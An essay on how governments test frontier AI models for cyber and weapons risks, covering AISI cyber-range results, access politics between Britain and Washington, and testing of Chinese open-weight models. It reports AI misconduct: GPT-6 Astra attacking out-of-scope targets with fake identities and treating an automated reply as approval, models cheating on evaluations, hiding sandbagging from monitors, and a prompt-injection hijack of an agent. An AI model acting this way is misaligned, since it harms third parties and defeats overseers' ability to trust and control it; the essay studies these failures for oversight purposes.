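In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported how Anthropic's model had done on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Most earlier tests were separate puzzles that each needed one or two skills, whereas a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines, and an early mistake can ruin the rest.

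The testers gave Mythos ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulated company had no security staff, and Mythos started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but did not conclude that it could defeat a well-defended one. Mythos failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck among the office computers, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

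Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Officials who had read only the first report would have had outdated information about the model, even though its name had not changed.

### What ten attempts can prove

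Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The first version of Mythos succeeded three times, which is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65% at 95% confidence. The newer version's six successes may not reflect a real improvement. If both versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in more than a third of such comparisons. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, and that makes a real improvement more likely.

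Small samples are most misleading when a model fails every time. Let $p$ be its true chance of success in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is $(1-p)^{10}$. The highest success rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26$$

A model that failed ten times out of ten could therefore still succeed about one time in four. More attempts lower this limit slowly:

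| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

This matters because an attacker can keep trying. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts in the test. An attacker who ran it 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

Time often limits the number of test runs more than money does. At $168 a run, the median cost of a successful attack by a later OpenAI model, 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Three hundred runs on one simulated network would measure a model's success rate on that network precisely, but that rate would be a poor guide to how the model would do against a hospital with different software.

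### The findings on GPT-6 Astra

The institute's September report instead examined whether a model would stay within its instructions. AI agents had already broken into real systems during tests that summer. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes a simulation that the testers based on those cases. They gave the model difficult security challenges and watched whether it attacked anything outside the exercise. They looked especially for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will later install.

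GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra used fake identities to deceive the simulated developers who maintained the software. After the testers clarified the permitted targets in the instructions, it still occasionally attacked others.

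Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the earlier models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably not written by a person. A rule requiring AI agents to seek approval would have been of little use here because no person was available to refuse.

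OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both the British and OpenAI results can be right, since most coding tasks give a model less reason to break the rules than a hacking challenge it cannot otherwise solve. But a reader who had only OpenAI's tests would have concluded that Astra was safer in this respect, while the British tests found it less safe in the setting where a breach could do most damage.

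To its credit, OpenAI included the British findings in the system card, but it left them out of the launch announcement, which far more people read. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out the omission.

The testers' main doubt is that Astra may have detected it was in a simulation. If so, it had less reason to spare the fake targets and might behave better on the real internet. They still consider the behaviour concerning and think the model could attempt it outside a simulation.

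### How Britain lost access and regained it

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a group of American organisations only. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

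On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. That week Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed at the United Nations that the institute take a leading role in AI safety worldwide.

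British ministers then lobbied for access. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change the next day. The newspaper credited Narayan's lobbying, while he gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together. Testing resumed with at least one company. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported OpenAI's statement that the institute had examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

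Accounts differ on what Washington had asked for. Politico reported that the Americans wanted to test models first and that the British could follow. Bloomberg, in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, likewise wrote that the companies were not to share models "without prior review by US authorities". But Rozen, reporting The Telegraph's story for Reuters, described a request not to share new models with the institute at all before release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* called it a ban.

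A request to let the Americans test first may have much the same effect as a ban on British testing. Suppose a company gives American officials a model 30 days before release. If they finish in 10 days, the British have 20 left. If they take 28, the British have two, which is too little time for a test that needs a week. The request would have protected British testing only if it had included a deadline for the American tests.

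It is also unclear whether the policy was new. The American official said that Washington had applied it to every new frontier model, while Bloomberg reported a change. The official's account fits the British test of Astra only if American agencies finished their own review early enough. No one has established why the institute did not test Mythos 5.1. LBC blames the White House request, while ITPro treats the two as separate setbacks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. If the request also explains why Mythos was not tested, the interruption lasted at least 40 days.

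Britain needed permission from both the company and the company's government. In April 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart signed an agreement to test advanced models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI. The agreement did not stop Washington from intervening in 2026, and press accounts attribute the reversal to lobbying and the royal summit, not to the agreement. Persuasion worked for Britain, a close ally with testers whom American companies find useful. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

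A British law could solve only part of the problem. Parliament could ban companies from selling a model in Britain until the institute had tested it. But a company could release the model everywhere else first, and the American government could still forbid the company to send the model abroad. Britain is a valuable market, but the law would be much stronger if several countries passed it together.

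In 2026 the institute showed little sign of softening its findings, even though it depends on goodwill. It published its report on Astra four days after Politico revealed the White House request, when offending an American company was especially risky, and OpenAI still gave it the next model. Softening remains a risk, though, because outsiders cannot see which findings an institute decides not to publish.

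### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the results

The American government has its own voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the agreements were not legally binding. The British and American institutes tested two models together later that year. Trump's order of June 2026 added a separate voluntary arrangement that involves the NSA.

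Such testing can improve a product. In July 2025 CAISI found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff first thought that attackers could not use the flaws, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). OpenAI repaired the flaws. Its commercial interest in finding them helps explain why it cooperates without a legal duty.

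Unlike Britain, the European Union has the legal power to make companies let it test their models. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when it cannot do so from documents alone. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.

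This power has applied since August 2026, but it is mainly useful after a model has reached the European market. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission early about very large models, but does not make them wait for an official test before release. Millions of people may therefore already be using a model by the time the Commission demands access to it. Britain can see some models earlier, but only if the developers agree.

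The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on auditors hired by the six companies that signed it. Financial auditing, in which companies have long hired the accountants who check their books, shows the risk of this arrangement. The energy company Enron also paid its auditor large consulting fees. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The accord has no comparable legal backing. An auditor of internal controls may also confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without finding out whether the tests were any good.

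In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and follow its models during development. OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could examine models that the company uses only internally, which tests tied to public release would miss. They could also watch staff decide how to respond to a bad result. But evaluators who share an office with developers for months may come to adopt their views, and the company could end the arrangement. The evaluators' usefulness depends largely on whether they may publish their findings, or at least warn a government, without the company's consent.

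Private testers can also pay for their own work. In December the American security company Gray Swan launched public comparisons of leading models. Gray Swan (2026) says that it funds these itself and controls what it publishes, unlike the private evaluations it conducts for AI laboratories. The companies it compares include its customers, and it developed 12 of its 17 public tests with Nvidia. But it publishes the results, so others can examine them.

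| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who sees the results | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | British taxpayers | British government, if the company agrees | Company and officials, the public in part | None |
| CAISI and NSA | American taxpayers | US government | Company and officials, the public in part | None under the voluntary agreements |
| European Commission | EU budget | Commission | Commission and company | Can restrict or recall a model in the EU |
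| White House accord's auditors | Company | Company | Company, others if it agrees | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the company's terms | Company decides whom to admit | Depends on the company's terms | None |
| Gray Swan's public tests | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | Anyone | None |

Public funding makes a tester less dependent on the company, but it does not determine who learns the results. A state institute bound by a strict confidentiality agreement may tell the public less than a paid auditor whose full report the company must release. Control over the results probably matters more to a foreign government than who pays for the testing, because without that control it would have to trust whatever summary the company or the company's home government chose to share.

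### Why a pass means less than a failure

When a model completes a simulated attack without cheating, testers know that it has the necessary skills. Failure doesn't prove that it lacks them, because the model may have had too little time or poor tools, or may have deliberately performed below its ability.

A model that recognises a test might behave better because it expects to be watched, or break rules more freely because it thinks no real person can be harmed. Testers who know that a model recognised the test therefore still cannot tell whether their result is too high or too low. A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could hide this from monitors that read its reasoning when the company instructed it to evade them. The finding does not show that the model would do so without instruction.

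Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. Souly and colleagues had models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI laboratory, and the models could not reliably distinguish the resulting records from those of real use. Testers can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its actual work, if the company shares them. Both methods help, but a more capable model may detect clues that earlier models missed.

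Lack of effort by testers is easier to correct. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its standard cyber tasks so that it can compare them over time. With that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It completed the sixth every time only after the testers removed the limit. The institute therefore also runs tests with far higher token limits, and expects that even those understate what the strongest models can do.

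Test conditions can also make a model look stronger than it is. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July that every model the institute tested sometimes cheated in its cyber evaluations, by doing something prohibited or outside the exercise to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. A score that counts these successes reflects rule-breaking as well as skill, so testers also have to read the records to see how the model reached the goal.

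The institute's hardest network shows that errors in both directions can occur in one test. The institute spent five months building "Zero Energy", which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded on its first try. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Applying the earlier arithmetic in reverse, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on that network at 95% confidence.

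A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network also had no human defenders and that the testers had turned off one of its protections for technical reasons. But bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide could have improved the results, which the institute called "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models may be able to do more than this in a laboratory and still fail against a company with an active security team.

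Short deadlines make all these problems worse. Testers can prepare by building and checking their simulations before a model arrives. The institute has also released a tool that stops repeating a test once its result is precise enough and uses the saved runs on tests whose results are still uncertain. But preparation helps only with dangers that someone has already thought of. The testers who examined Astra based their simulation on earlier incidents, and they describe finding new kinds of failure as an urgent and unsolved problem.

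Testing carries its own risks. In one exercise, the institute gave agents access to the live internet to make the test realistic, and the agents acted against real people and organisations. It later ran Zero Energy without internet access, which was safer but less like the conditions a real attacker would face.

Finally, developers can change a model after the test, as they did between the two versions of Mythos Preview. A company could publish a digital fingerprint of the version that outsiders tested, so that an official with access to the released model's files could check whether the two match. The fingerprint would not show whether a change was harmless. To find that out, testers need the new version and enough time to repeat at least the most important tests, and Britain can get these only if the company agrees and Washington does not object.

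## Testing between rivals

A government can test an open-weight model without permission, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. American and British officials have examined leading Chinese models this way on their own machines.

### Chinese models in American and British laboratories

In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing agency, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick to get round safety rules, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the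 American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them.

That November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI (2026) treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. A model of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

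$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times higher. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

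Britain's AI Security Institute published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks, set at skill levels from a data analyst with no security training to an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

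The institute treats this gap as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards. The open models were also cheaper, with a full run on the simulated network costing an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may have slightly underestimated those models' abilities.

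How far a model trails depends on who picks the test, as the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show:

| Who chose the tests | What they measure | How far V4 Pro trails |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks in its own technical report | About 2 months |
| British institute | 70 short cyber tasks | About 5 months |
| British institute | The 32-step network | At least 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |

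All four results can be honest. CAISI's has the advantage that its staff fixed their list of benchmarks before seeing any scores.

The two institutes then tested a Chinese model together. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the parameters by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measured how far it could turn each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine, while the strongest models reached it on about 20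 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying any of these attacks.

### Are the testers neutral?

Beijing's public replies to American criticism of these models have dealt mainly with copying. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denies that Chinese companies built models by distillation, or training on a rival model's outputs, and adds that companies in both countries commonly use the technique. In September 2026 an American intelligence advisory accused Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale. The Foreign Ministry called the accusation a smear and credited Chinese self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

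Some of the sharpest criticism of the tests comes from *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, a post on the developer Hartford's personal blog. Hartford calls CAISI's 2025 evaluation a political "hit piece" and objects that it offers no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lent weight to the charge that it was political when he introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they proved that American AI "dominates". CAISI was more careful, warning that its measurements had known limitations and did not show any model to be superior in general, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

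The agency's instructions also make it poorly suited to test rivals' systems impartially. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the agency's new name, lists among its duties helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". In April 2026 the White House removed the agency's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, according to Asia Society. In October the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, CNA reports in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

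In June, the press reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication continue, partly because the tests help businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Budd (2026)). CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the next month, so the reported order, whose scope is unclear, did not keep results about Chinese models secret for long.

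Even so, the measurements look sound. CAISI has published findings favorable to Chinese developers. It found that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that no publicly known attack could hijack agents built on that model. British testers, who answer to another government, also found that the Chinese models were behind.

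Z.ai could object to the way CAISI compared how often GLM-5.2 and the American models refused dangerous requests. CAISI ran the Chinese model on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service, but left the American companies' filters on, which favours the American models. The comparison is still useful, because someone who downloads GLM-5.2 for an attack won't install Z.ai's filters either.

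### Where testing without consent stops

A closed model stays on its developer's servers. A foreign official could open an account and question it, but the developer would see every question, could block the account and would choose which version the official tested. The official would also have to test the model with its safeguards on. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. The official could not test an unreleased model through an account.

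The British and Americans tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot was hosting it and before its parameters were public. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their cyber tests and had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. They could run the rest once the parameters were public, but by then nobody could have recalled the model.

Washington can check much of what China builds because most leading Chinese models are open. The strongest American models are closed, so Beijing can check only lesser ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. The United States therefore has little reason to offer access to its models in exchange for access to China's. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers say proper safety assessment requires access to the system, and that people in Washington easily hear this as a request for American technology. The American position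 would weaken quickly if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models' parameters.

### Who tests for catastrophic risks in China

China's best-known official guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee and the state's computer emergency team issued in 2024 and revised in September 2025. The revision covers cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and introduces grades of risk. The framework describes dangers and how to manage them, but is not a test.

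The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has done more of the testing. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing catastrophic risks with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. The framework sets red lines that no model should cross and lower yellow lines as warnings. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models and judged that none had crossed a red line, though it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory is independent of DeepSeek and Z.ai, but it is still part of the industry because it builds its own models.

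The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the most regular evaluations. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). The ratings mainly cover the safety of models that write code, not weapons or loss of control, so a "high" rating does not mean that a model could help cause a catastrophe.

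Companies volunteer for CAICT's tests, and those that registered for the 2026 round were to receive certificates after testing in June and July. CAICT recruits them through an industry alliance and does not name most of the models in its reports. A foreign government could learn from these reports that Chinese testers find serious faults, but rarely which products have them. Chinese rules also do not require companies to have experts regularly attack their models. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, says in an interview cited by ChinAI that the system relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

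The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing organisations, including CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory. It does no testing of its own, although at international meetings it often looks like China's equivalent of the British institute. Another of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make joint work awkward.

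China also has no known equivalent of the secret testing that the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, has done since April 2024. The NNSA and the national laboratories examine Anthropic's models in a Top Secret facility to find out whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society writes that Chinese testers do not seem to have built comparable ties with the security services.

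### Four ways to test by agreement

**Exchanging test methods** is the only arrangement that the two governments have said they expect to try. In his November speech in New York, Bessent said they expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. Experts from each country might explain how many attempts they allow a model, how they switch off safeguards and how they catch a model that cheats, but they would keep their test questions and results to themselves.

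Each side would learn which dangers the other looks for and which it has overlooked. But a government could describe a careful procedure that its testers never follow. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, accepts this but thinks a long technical conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Usually, only an official who has run a test can say what went wrong with it.

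Much of this material is already public. Britain gives away its testing software, CAISI publishes its formulas, and a university developed the Chrome benchmark. But the Americans keep their main cyber test classified, and the NSA is unlikely to explain it to Chinese officials.

**Testing one's own models and sharing the results** requires more. The two governments would agree on a test, then each would run it on its own companies' models and send the other the scores. The scores would show roughly what a model can do, and a low score would also show where the model would be of little use as a weapon or a defence.

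The sender could lie about its test results, but it could also mislead by choosing which true results to report. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts at an attack. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. If its developer runs 20 batches of ten attempts, it has a 44% chance of getting at least one batch with no successes, and it can report that batch truthfully. The two sides could prevent this by registering the number of runs in advance, but each would have to trust that the other had not run the test privately beforehand.

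DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made V4 Pro look six months more advanced than CAISI found it to be. Developers want customers to see high scores, but a government that reports on dangerous abilities to a rival may prefer low ones. American testers could check a Chinese report once the model's parameters were public, but Beijing would have to take more on trust because Chinese testers could not check an American report on a closed model. The two governments have no such reporting arrangement, though American companies publish results that anyone in Beijing can read.

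A third country or an international body could test both sides' models. Each developer would give the tester access, and the tester would run the same tests on both models and give both governments the same report or only a pass or fail result. The rivals would learn little about each other beyond the results, but the tester would learn a lot about both, so it would become a new target for each side's spies. A developer could also hand over a weaker version of its model than the one it uses.

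The closest thing to such a tester is the network of AI safety institutes that governments launched in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The founders left China out, which Brookings regrets. In 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

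Members have run several joint exercises. For the launch, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, performance in several languages and a tendency to invent facts when summarising a text. In a second exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin. In a third, published in July 2025, they tested whether AI agents leaked private data, helped with fraud or carried out cyberattacks. Members mainly wanted to learn how to get comparable results in different laboratories. That is useful preparation, but none of these exercises required a government to show a rival an unreleased model.

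Finding a tester that both powers would accept is hard. Britain has the skill, but it is an American ally and tested Kimi K3 alongside CAISI. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, but Washington would be unlikely to trust it with GPT-6 Astra. Trump opposes international rules on AI, as VOA reported, and would probably see a UN testing body as a step towards them. Singapore may be the most plausible candidate, since it works with both powers and has helped lead the joint exercises.

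**Testing inside a secured facility** would avoid giving anyone a copy of the model. Some recent AI chips can run a program in a sealed mode that prevents even the machine's owner from reading it. The developer would load its model onto such a chip in encrypted form, and the tester would load its questions the same way, so neither would see the other's material. The chip would decrypt both internally, run the test and release only the score and a signed fingerprint of the software that ran.

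The chip is the weak point, because Nvidia makes the leading chips of this kind and Chinese officials would suspect that American intelligence could read them. American officials would likewise distrust a Chinese chip. A patient observer may also learn something about a model from how long the chip takes or how much power it draws. The fingerprint proves which model the chip tested, but not that the developer uses the same model elsewhere.

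Britain tried a lower-tech version with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where British staff with security clearance examined its source code. In 2018 the board that oversaw the centre said it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's products, partly because examiners could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. The centre showed that a Chinese company would let a foreign government examine its source code when a large contract depended on it, but OpenAI has no such contract to win in China.

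Secured testing of AI models exists only within one country or between partners, and no government has announced such a test with a rival. The NNSA's tests of Anthropic's models show that a company will let its own government test its models in a classified facility. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without seeing it.

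### Passing on a biological test

Asia Society suggests that nuclear, biological and chemical risks may be the easiest subject for technical exchange, because neither country wants such weapons to spread to third parties. However, a good biological test is dangerous to share. Cyber risks are harder to discuss because each government suspects the other of hacking it.

Suppose that American testers have written 200 questions about obtaining, growing and spreading a dangerous pathogen, and want Chinese testers to try them on a new Chinese model. Each question comes with an expert's answer, a list of the points that a useful answer must contain and a record of how often trained biologists get it right. The answers would teach an attacker, but the other parts would help too. The questions show which steps experts consider essential, the list of required points is close to a list of problems to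 solve, and the biologists' error rates show which steps defeat most people.

A Chinese weapons scientist might learn little from the file, but it would pass through more hands and computers in China, and someone could steal it from any of them. American officials would also worry about telling a foreign government which threats they consider most likely.

They could send less, at a cost:

| What the Americans send | What it could teach | What the Chinese testers lose |
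|---|---|---|
| Full test with answers | Methods, and where attackers usually fail | Nothing |
| Questions only | Which steps matter | A reliable way to mark answers |
| Summary of subjects and scores | Very little | Any means of repeating the test or judging its quality |
| Sealed test on a secured chip | Almost nothing if the seal holds | The reasons for a score, and the chance to spot bad questions |

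CAISI already uses the summary for its public reports. Its biology benchmark is private, and the GLM-5.2 report gives only how often a model answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than American models and fewer than other Chinese ones. The benchmark does not measure whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions could score as more dangerous than one that gave a short, accurate hint. Z.ai's engineers could not use the published rates to identify which answers to fix.

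A sealed test would give the Chinese testers a score for their own model. If the model answered 60% of the 200 questions usefully, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough for a warning. But the testers could not tell whether the model lacked the knowledge for the other 40% or refused to share it. This matters for an open-weight model because users can remove refusals but can't easily add missing knowledge. The test would also have to limit repeat runs, because a developer who could run it after every change to the model could lower the score without making the model safer.

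A combination may work better. The Americans could share 100 of the less revealing questions and keep back 100 equally difficult ones. Chinese developers might train their model to fail the shared questions, either on purpose or because the text leaked into the training data. American testers could detect this by running the hidden questions once the model's parameters were published. If the model's true score were 60% on both halves, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 14 points in only about one test in twenty. If it scored 20% on the shared half and 60% on the hidden one, someone had almost certainly trained it to fail the shared questions. However, this check is possible only after release, and only while Chinese companies keep publishing their models.

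### Is it worth the risk?

The strongest case for cooperation is that some dangers come from neither government. Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, warns in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that terrorists could use AI against both countries, for example to paralyse infrastructure or design a pathogen that doctors cannot treat. A Chinese open-weight model that helps them is as dangerous to China as to the United States. If American testers find that such a model gives good advice on pathogens, it is in both countries' interests for the testers to tell Beijing before the model's release and for Beijing to listen.

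Common measures would help the two governments understand each other's warnings. Even one agency's scores can differ between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the Chrome benchmark in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report published later that month. The difference is small and may be due to a change in set-up, but a similar gap between rivals' results could lead to accusations of bad faith.

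Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the fullest case for limited sharing. Under his approach, "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did, and officials would share information about some threats and test methods without bargaining over it. He expects no binding agreement soon. He would also reject a deal in which China offered safety measures in exchange for chips, because a government that tests its models only as a concession will test them badly. He argues that officials who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume that it does none and hurry their own work.

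Sheehan admits that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. He would share only what helps safety far more than capability, such as a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety and capability on one scale, and the people who decide may disagree most about the techniques that matter most. When in doubt, he would have experts discuss general approaches instead of details. That lowers the risk, but it would also give Chinese testers less useful information.

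The American allegation of industrial-scale copying is the most serious argument against letting a rival test closed models. A tester needs to ask a model many hard questions and keep its answers, as would someone trying to copy it. The British set of short cyber tasks allows up to $70\times5\times2.5$ million tokens, or 875 million, and ten runs on the simulated network allow another billion. Much of that is text the model reads, but the rest would show a rival how a leading model works through an attack. A sealed test would largely remove this objection if both sides trusted the chip. The objection has little force against exchanging methods, since no model changes hands. Brookings supports the dialogue but wants to keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda because the idea is, as Paul Triolo puts it, "politically radioactive" in the United States.

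Either government could also use test results for military advantage. In March 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about American plans to use AI tools to search China's power grids for weaknesses, and a spokesperson called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026)). A Chinese official who believes this will not want to tell Americans which flaws China's best model misses, because Chinese defenders may be using that model to find them. The American tests of open models already reveal some of these gaps, and China cannot stop those tests by refusing to cooperate.

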